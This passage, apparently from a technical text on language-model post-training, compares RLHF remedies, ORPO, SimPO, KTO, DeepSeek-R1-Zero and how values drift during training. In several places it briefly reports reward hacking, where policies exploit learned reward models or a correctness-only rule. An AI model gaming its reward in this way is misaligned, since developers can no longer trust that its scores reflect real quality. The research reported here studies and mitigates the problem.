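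The ideal procedure would retrain the reward model after every policy update. To make the method practical, Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 generated responses, which divides training into two or three stages. Each time, they also make the current policy the new reference policy for the KL penalty, since the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Retraining more often made the results worse, perhaps because each new stage also starts with an untrained value network.

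### Results on summaries and chat

In the main experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs from each SFT model. It also judged how often each trained policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset.

| Task and model | SFT | DPO | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
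| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO for PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Using three stages beat ordinary PPO by 9 to 28 points on summaries but by about 3 on chat. Only the result in the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three stages.

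Most of this gain may have come from changing the reference policy. In a single-run test with Pythia 1B on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Updating the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with three stages reached 71.7%, so the new reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

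It's also unclear how much of the remaining four points comes from the weights. They are so nearly equal that retraining is close to fitting a second reward model on the same data. That model would make partly different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first one might benefit from the switch alone. Ackermann and colleagues report no run that retrains with equal weights. They tried powers up to 0.03, which gives a much stronger correction. Every setting beat PPO, but there was no clear trend.

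The best evidence that the weights themselves help comes from a toy problem in which each response is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. Three rounds of training with unflattened weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stalled.

### When the comparisons come from another model

Developers can compute the weights only if they know the probability that the original model gave to each response. This is simple if they sampled the responses from their own SFT model. In a dataset such as UltraFeedback, the responses come from several models, and the probabilities aren't available for some of them. Human-written responses, which appeared in many of the 2020 summarisation comparisons, have no such probability.

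One fallback, used by a 2024 variant of DPO called weighted preference optimisation, is to weight each comparison by the current policy's probabilities alone. This adjustment is correct only if the original model was equally likely to write every response. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the variant scored up to 3 points above ordinary DPO on summaries, except with Pythia 2.8B, and 1 to 3 points below it on chat.

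This difficulty doesn't arise with a base model, because a developer who has the model can calculate its probabilities. The problem is instead the size of the weights. In the bread example, the base model gives a good answer (A) 0.1% of the time, a poor answer (B) 0.4% and no answer (C) the rest of the time. Suppose the policy has since reached the SFT model's rates of 30%, 60% and 10%.

| Pair | Expected number in 60,000 base-model pairs | Importance weight |
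|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 45,000 |
| A and C | 119 | 30 |
| B and C | 478 | 15 |
| Two Cs | 59,400 | 0.01 |

The correction is exactly right on average. The data is expected to contain about half a pair of this kind, which at a weight of 45,000 counts as much as the 21,600 such pairs that the SFT model would have supplied. But there is a 62% chance that the data contains no such pair, leaving nothing to reweight. If it contains one, that single label counts 45,000 times, and there is a 10% chance that the label marks the poor answer as better.

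Flattening the weights avoids that risk but also removes almost all of the correction. Raising them to the power 0.001 gives an A–B pair a weight of 1.01 and a pair of Cs a weight of 0.995, so the reward model still learns almost entirely from non-answers. Importance weighting therefore works best when the policy has moved a modest distance from the model that generated the data.

### Reward models that suit one policy and not another

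A reward model can also be a poor match for a policy from the start, as *RewardBench 2* found when Llama-based reward models were used to train Tülu 3's SFT model with PPO. Before PPO, the SFT model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The table covers 14 of the 17 reward models and omits three that were deliberately trained poorly. Its last column shows how well each reward model chose the best of 16 responses from the same SFT model, on a slightly different set of tests.

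| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained from Tülu 3 models | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two trained from Tülu 3's SFT model on comparisons from other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet PPO barely improved the policy when it used them. They could clearly assess Tülu 3's ordinary responses, and the problem appeared only when training could push the policy towards responses they scored too highly.

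Starting the reward model from the same model family as the policy was not enough, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ in their later training. However, reward models trained from Tülu 3's final checkpoint worked as well as those trained from its SFT model. The cause is uncertain. *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they started from, but it didn't show that this explains the PPO results. The experiment used only one policy, so the size of the effect may differ with other policies.

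### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

As in the bread example, training can be slow even when the reward model is accurate. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of the policy's responses. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy learns little from each update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these differences by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. The experiment put all the reward models' scores on a common scale so that no model had higher variance just because its scores were larger numbers.

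The researchers measured this for the reward models they had trained for Pythia-2.8B, treating the stronger model that supplied the labels as the true reward. They also built an artificial reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives them scores that are close together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs | 66.0% | 0.630 |
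| Trained on half own pairs, half UltraFeedback pairs | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the learned models stopped helping sooner and sometimes made the policy worse.

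After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to make the point. High variance isn't enough by itself either. Among four public reward models tested on other policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but true reward didn't rise to match because the model was too inaccurate.

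The scores from a reward model trained on a base model's outputs can vary less as the policy improves. Suppose the reward model has learned only to tell answers from non-answers, scoring every answer 0 and every non-answer −4. When 10% of the policy's responses are non-answers, the variance of the scores is 1.44. The variance falls to 0.16 when non-answers make up 1% of responses, and to zero when they disappear. The true reward would still have a variance of about 1.1 when non-answers make up 1%, because it separates good answers from poor ones. Training with the learned reward would therefore stall at a policy that always answers but hasn't learned to answer well.

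A reward model can have faults of this kind even when its benchmark accuracy is high. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reward models for multi-step reasoning and found that many do worse on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels or answer formats.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers who pay for new labels can get more from each one by choosing the pairs carefully. They usually draw both responses from the current policy, but Feng and colleagues point out that this gives too little influence to pairs with a large difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2 points predicts an 88% preference for the higher-reward response, and a difference of 4 points predicts 98%. Mistaking a difference of 4 for 2 therefore changes the predicted preference by only 10 percentage points, whereas mistaking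 a difference of 2 for 0 changes it by 38.

Their method, PILAF, compensates by sampling widely separated pairs more often. For some pairs, it draws one response from each of two altered versions of the policy π:

π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^r̂(x, y)

π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^−r̂(x, y)

Here r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, and ∝ means "proportional to". The other pairs come from π as usual. Compared with ordinary sampling, the sampling rule in the theoretical version makes pairs whose implicit rewards differ by 2 points about 2.4 times as common relative to pairs with equal implicit rewards. Feng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight for each prompt, the DPO update then points in nearly the same direction as an update on the true objective.

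The PILAF paper tested its sampling method by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO in repeated rounds, using a reward model to supply the labels. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with over 40% less labelling and computation. People's labels are less consistent than a reward model's scores, so the saving could differ with human labellers.

### What each remedy costs and what it could rescue

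| Remedy | New labels | Extra computing | Effect on a reward model trained on base-model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons each round | Many | Sampling, retraining and more reinforcement learning | Should repair it once the policy often answers |
| Importance weighting | None | About 19% more training time | Little, because there are almost no pairs of answers to reweight |
| Choosing pairs with PILAF | Fewer than ordinary sampling | More complicated sampling | None in the first round, possible savings later |
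| Stronger KL penalty | None | None | Keeps the policy close to a model that rarely answers |
| Starting the reward model from the policy's own lineage | None | None, if chosen in advance | Doesn't supply the missing comparisons |

None of these studies began with comparisons from a base model, so the last column is partly inference. The figure for importance weighting comes from Ackermann and colleagues, whose three-stage run took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

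New human comparisons cost the most. At $0.67 per judgement, the estimate cited in the fixed-budget study, a round of 60,000 would cost about $40,000. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated rounds by assuming the constants in their PPO formula stay the same each round. Under that assumption, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the gold score. Going from one round to three adds 1.10 · b · d, but going from three to five adds only 0.51 · b · d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds.

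A small second round of comparisons could greatly improve a reward model trained on base-model outputs. The first reward model only has to score answers above non-answers, so that the policy begins to answer. If the policy then reaches the SFT model's rates in the bread example, 2,500 new pairs, costing about $1,700, would include about 900 that compare a good answer with a poor one. Getting as many from the base model would have taken more than 100 million pairs. The developer should keep the old comparisons in the training data, as researchers did in the online GPT-2 runs of 2019, so that the reward model still scores non-answers below answers.

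## Training without a separate supervised stage: ORPO and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Zephyr's DPO-only run suggests that a base model needs example answers before it can learn much from comparisons. Two later projects trained base models without a separate supervised stage and got good results. ORPO, a 2024 method for training on comparisons, combines the supervised loss and a preference loss in one formula. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained without example answers, but its developers replaced people's preferences with programs that check whether an answer is correct.

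### ORPO's loss

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from the problem that the supervised fine-tuning loss does not penalise worse responses. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both kinds became more probable, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Two answers to the same prompt share a style and many words, so training on the preferred one also raises the probability of the other.

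Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) keeps the supervised loss and adds a penalty:

L(ORPO) = L(SFT) + λ · L(OR)

L(OR) = − log σ( log odds(y_w | x) − log odds(y_l | x) )

odds(y | x) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the response's tokens, so a long response isn't penalised for its length. L(SFT) is −log p for the preferred response, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula has no reference policy, so a training step needs half as many passes through a network as a DPO step.

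The supervised term dominates at the values of λ that Hong and colleagues used, which were between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. Suppose p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The supervised loss is 0.69. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so L(OR) is 0.51, which adds only 0.05 to the total when λ is 0.1. Training then pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up about 16 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down.

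The supervised term also addresses the problem in Zephyr's DPO-only run, where answers didn't stop, because the tokens it makes more probable include the one that ends a response.

### ORPO from base models

Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback, the collection of comparisons used to train Zephyr. AlpacaEval 2 is harder than AlpacaEval because it compares a model's answers with GPT-4's instead of an older model's.

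| Model and training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion), SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's own RLHF model | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on a cleaned version of the data | 91.41% | 12.20% |

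The Mistral rows are the most useful because Zephyr's DPO-only run used the same base model and nearly the same comparisons. That run scored 30.76% on AlpacaEval, 57 points below ORPO. The two runs differed in learning rate as well as loss, since Hong and colleagues list a peak rate 16 times as high as the one in Zephyr's DPO stage. Even so, a base model can evidently become a good chat model from comparisons alone if the loss also trains it to imitate the preferred responses.

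It is harder to judge how much the penalty adds to that imitation. In the Zephyr project, supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat alone took Mistral 7B to 85.65%, so the supervised term might account for most of ORPO's 87.92%. The gain on Phi-2 looks much larger, but the supervised baseline had one pass over the data, while ORPO had up to ten, from which the researchers kept the best checkpoint. When they trained Llama 2 with SFT and then DPO, they could not evaluate the outputs. They take this as support for ORPO, but Meta's chat model shows that supervised training followed by preference training can work on that base model, so something probably went wrong with the baseline.

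They also compared the methods on smaller OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. ORPO beat SFT in 69% to 84% of comparisons. It beat DPO in 42% to 51% of comparisons at 125 and 350 million parameters, and in 58% and 71% on the two datasets at 1.3 billion.

With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the probability of Mistral's preferred responses rose and that of the rejected ones did not fall. With λ at 1, both probabilities fell while the gap between them widened, much as often happens under DPO. On MT-Bench, the model with the larger λ did better at role play and the humanities but worse at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information.

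### Absorbed, not removed

ORPO still includes supervised training, but it uses the preferred responses as the examples instead of running a separate stage with its own dataset. DPO only requires a preferred response to be better than the rejected one, while ORPO also requires it to be good enough to imitate.

In the bread example, the preferred response would be a non-answer in about 99% of 60,000 pairs sampled from the base model, because both responses in nearly every pair are non-answers. Training on these pairs with ORPO would teach the model to write more non-answers. ORPO works from a base model when stronger models have written the responses being compared, as they had for UltraFeedback.

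A separate supervised stage still seems to help. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) mention in a footnote to *SimPO* that ORPO did better starting from an SFT model than from a base model, though they give no scores for the base model start. The SFT model had also seen about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, so the advantage may come from the additional data and not from the order of the stages.

In the 2026 experiments on finding security flaws, Li and colleagues likewise found that extra supervised training beforehand helped ORPO, though less than half as much as it helped DPO. ORPO can make up for some missing supervised training because its loss includes a supervised term, whereas DPO relies on what the starting policy already does. Feng and Pilanci describe ORPO as one of the methods that reduce dependence on the supervised stage, which fits this result better than saying that ORPO removes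 the need for that stage.

### SimPO drops the reference policy and keeps the supervised start

A method can also do without the reference policy while depending fully on the supervised model as its starting point. SimPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

L(SimPO) = − log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a margin by which the preferred response must lead, usually set between 0.5 and 1.5. Meng and colleagues wanted training to optimise the same quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a preferred response with a higher average log-probability than the rejected one, because DPO measures each response relative to the reference policy.

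SimPO's formula contains no supervised term and no penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Meng and colleagues still found only a modest KL divergence from that model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they have already learned. They caution that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still produce a degenerate model.

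One set of experiments followed Zephyr's recipe, starting every method from the same SFT model. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Method | Reference policy | Supervised term in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | No | Yes | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| DPO | Yes | No | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| KTO | Yes | No | 13.1% | 14.2% |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 14.7% | 12.2% |
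| SimPO | No | No | 21.5% | 22.0% |

SimPO scored highest without using a reference policy, so a developer who starts from a reasonable SFT model may not need to keep a frozen copy of it. A better starting policy mattered more than any of these losses. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 26.0%, above every result in the last column, before Meng and colleagues trained it further. SimPO then raised its score to 44.7%.

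This comparison is not evidence that SimPO would work from a base model. Features that good and bad responses share, such as stopping after the answer, largely cancel out in SimPO's loss, as they do in DPO's.

### KTO and the claim that strong models can skip SFT

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, make a stronger claim. They report that a sufficiently good base model can go straight to KTO, the method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, with no loss of quality. KTO raises the value of

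σ( β · (r − z₀) ) for a good response, and σ( β · (z₀ − r) ) for a bad one

where r is log( π / π_ref ) for that response and z₀ is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference policy. A change that makes every response more probable, whatever its quality, also raises z₀ and gains nothing. Unlike ORPO, this loss contains no supervised term, and when a developer skips SFT, the reference policy is the base model itself.

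*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* reports that, with the original Llama models at 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO without SFT was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. This was not true of any other method tested. DPO without SFT produced much longer responses and often invented whole conversations, a failure similar to Zephyr's. The paper suggests that KTO succeeded because it kept responses at roughly their usual length, though the stable length may be a sign of its success and not the cause.

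They later repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59% | 65.15% | 60.20% |
| KTO only | 11.25% | 65.26% | 57.92% |

The first column is the best evidence for the claim, because the prompts for that test contain no examples of how to answer. The other two tests are easier for a model without supervised training, because the researchers put three worked examples before each BIG-Bench Hard question and eight before each GSM8K problem, which showed the model what a solution looks like.

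This makes the result easier to reconcile with the fixed-budget study, in which Raghavendra and colleagues found a cold start under KTO as well as DPO. Their mathematics prompt described the format in words, and the model had to learn it. The learning rate may also matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate for KTO ten times DPO's usual one, which would help a base model that has a lot to change. A strong base model may therefore not need SFT before KTO for general chat, but this is less certain for tasks with an unfamiliar format.

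### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a template and two rules

All of these methods use responses that somebody has already judged. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that was trained without comparisons or example answers. It began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.

The researchers put each question into a short template. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, and specifies the tags that should enclose the reasoning and the answer. The question follows, and the text ends where the assistant's reply should begin. The template contains no worked example or advice on how to reason, but it makes an answer a far more natural continuation than another question.

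The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, which a program checked by comparing mathematical answers with the known result and running code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

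They trained the model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one question and gives each an advantage:

A = ( r − average reward of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer out of 16 is correct and the rewards differ only because of correctness, the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and the other 15 get −0.26 each.

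Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

Two of the SFT model's four uses in RLHF were no longer needed, because there were no comparisons to generate responses for and no reward model to initialise. The base model replaced the SFT model in the other two, as the starting policy and the first reference policy.

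### Large gains in mathematics, worse at instructions

On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model with conventional supervised training and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

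DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, winning 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, below the 58.6% of its base model.

These faults follow from the reward, which ignored language and clarity and gave no credit for following instructions other than the one to use the tags. Developers must write such habits into a rule for it to reward them, whereas a supervised model learns them from its examples even if nobody has listed them.

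### Why a rule can work from a base model

A base model's outputs contain few answers, so the scores of a reward model trained on them become unreliable once the policy starts to answer. A rule that compares a number with the correct one is not learned from data, so it scores an answer the same way throughout training, whether the policy started as a base model or a tuned one. Xu and colleagues could also start their PPO run on programming problems from a pretrained model because test cases supplied the reward.

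But the base model must sometimes succeed. When all 16 answers in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares two values of p: 15.6%, R1-Zero's initial score on AIME, and 0.1%, the rate at which the base model in the bread example gives a good answer.

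| Answers sampled | p = 15.6% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 93% | 1.6% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

At the higher rate, about 30 of the 32 questions in a step would get at least one correct answer. At the lower rate, only about 40% of steps would produce any correct answers, even though each step generates 512 answers. Training could still progress, since each success makes the next more likely, but most of the early computation would be wasted. At the lower rate, it would take about 2,700 answers per question to reach the same 93% chance of getting at least one right.

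This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. An average of 15.6% could also mean that the model nearly always solves a few problems and never solves the rest. Sampling 16 answers would then help much less. DeepSeek's training questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, so the model probably had easier problems to start on.

Rules can also reward the wrong thing. In the security experiments, rewarding a model only for saying correctly whether code was vulnerable led to reward hacking. Li and colleagues got better results when another language model checked whether the explanation identified the true cause. That judge was given the correct explanation, which made its task much easier than judging an open-ended answer. DeepSeek's researchers similarly found that a language model judging short answers against a known solution was fairly resistant to exploitation,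 but that the approach did not extend well to long pieces of writing.

### Abilities already present in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base often followed precise instructions before any fine-tuning, scoring 58.6% on IF-Eval. This made it a very different starting point from GPT-3, which continued an instruction as if it were a worksheet.

Its pretraining data may explain why. DeepSeek's researchers say they used only ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add text written by models. But some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the data also included a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning. The researchers believe this let the base model produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. Such text is very close to supervised examples, so a "base model" pretrained partly on it has already had some of the training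 that SFT would provide.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Its pretraining data therefore could not have included a reasoning model's solutions. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. So the method doesn't depend on copying an earlier reasoning model, although the pretraining data could still have contained chatbot answers and ordinary worked solutions.

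Early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had failed. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores hardly improved. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model needs a large model. Later results suggest that size isn't the only factor. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 survey of attempts to replicate the work, gives a score of 56.4% on AIME 2024 for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which Xiaomi trained from its own 7-billion-parameter base model. That is higher than the 47.0% DeepSeek's researchers got from a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters.

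Differences in pretraining are a likely reason, though the training methods differed too. Pretraining differences could also explain why skipping supervised fine-tuning helped Qwen models but not Llama in the BLEUBERI experiments.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 began with a small supervised set

To make DeepSeek-R1, the model intended for users, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long solutions before reinforcement learning. They say they did this mainly for product reasons, because they wanted reasoning that people could follow, written in the first person and in the language of the question.

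The supervised examples used first in R1's training began as outputs of R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. The researchers sampled several of its solutions to each problem, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. People wrote some of the sample rewrites that guided DeepSeek-V3 and checked the results.

The researchers then alternated between the two kinds of training.

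| Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1: small supervised set | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2: reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3: supervised training on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, stage 4: reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

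The small supervised set worked as intended. After training on it, the model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero at following instructions and twice as high on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, it was already far above the base model's 15.6%, having learned from solutions that R1-Zero discovered.

The researchers skipped SFT for R1-Zero because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. R1's results after its second stage give this some support. After supervised training and then reinforcement learning, R1 was still 4 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and 14 points behind on a Chinese mathematics competition. But R1's training at that stage also included a reward for keeping to one language, which the researchers found slightly reduced performance, so SFT may not have caused the gap.

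Li and colleagues found a clearer case of this problem in work on security flaws. More supervised training kept helping DPO and ORPO, but too much limited the gains from GRPO because the overfitted model no longer explored enough different answers. Developers may therefore want less supervised training before reinforcement learning than before DPO.

### Learned rewards still come late

DeepSeek's researchers did use learned reward models for R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. One scored helpfulness and the other safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses generated and judged by DeepSeek-V3, which was itself a tuned model. Training on these rewards for longer led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that preference rewards become feasible only once earlier stages have made the model's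 reasoning stable.

AI-judged rewards have also worked without human feedback during training, though on a model that was already instruction-tuned. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort people by having it talk to a simulated user, played by another language model, whose emotional state determined the reward. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The researchers say that starting from a modestly aligned model gave them a stronger baseline and faster convergence. The clearest cases of a learned reward applied directly to a base model are still the GPT-2 summaries of 2019, which were mostly copied from the source text, and the 2023 RLCD project, whose prompts were already written as conversations.

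Developers mostly still put supervised training first, although reinforcement learning can evidently begin without it, partly because supervised training can take less compute. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the same base model. Several teams that tried to replicate R1 then used DeepSeek's fine-tuned models as starting policies for their own reinforcement learning. One resulting model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, reached 69.8%, compared with 55.5% for the supervised model it started from.

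Sparse rewards are another reason to use a supervised stage. Li and colleagues use one so that the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to be efficient. DeepSeek's researchers consider supervised examples indispensable for tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can check the answer. For these tasks, they used human annotation to create supervised data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

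## Tracing values through training: what the supervised stage fixes in place

A supervised dataset meant to teach a model to answer questions also contains opinions, which the model can learn too. Later preference training often leaves those opinions in place. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when models' answers on contested topics changed during supervised and preference training.

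### Measuring a model's stance

The researchers used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They compared two public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. They trained on about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

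The researchers tested the models with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

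A model's stance on a topic is the average of the probabilities, and the drift is the change in that average over a training stage. For example, if neutral answers rise from 20% to 50%, the drift is 0.30.

### What changed in each stage

Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the training data. Among the examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

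Neutral doesn't necessarily mean balanced. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed more than one side.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the supervised models, using about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They describe the effect on values as minimal or absent, which seems a little too strong given their UltraFeedback figures. The table shows the change in neutral answers.

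| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

All nine changes are in the same direction, and the largest is nearly two-thirds the size of WildChat's effect on immigration. Preference training made the models less neutral, but usually changed their stance less than SFT could.

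### Why ordinary comparisons carry little signal about values

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low "value gap" in the preference data. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

Suppose a response's reward is v + q, where v depends on its stance and q on everything else, such as clarity. If both responses in a pair share a stance, v cancels from the difference in rewards, so v doesn't affect the loss. A reward model trained only on such pairs gets no direct signal to score one stance above another, and neither does DPO's implicit reward. For a similar reason, Zephyr learned little from its comparisons about when to stop.

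If the learned reward treats all stances equally, the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. Suppose an SFT model is neutral 80% of the time and supportive 20% of the time, with answers of equal quality. The best policy has the same split at every value of β, so weakening the KL penalty would not change it.

The penalty starts to matter once the comparisons favour a stance. If supportive answers score 0.2 points higher than neutral ones, their odds are multiplied by e^(0.2/β). Supportive answers rise from 20% to only 23% when β is 1, but to 65% when β is 0.1.

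### Comparisons with a deliberate value gap

To test their explanation, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics. They marked the supporting answer as preferred in half of the experiments and the opposing answer in the other half. The table shows how much more common the preferred stance became, averaged over all 11 topics.

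| SFT model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
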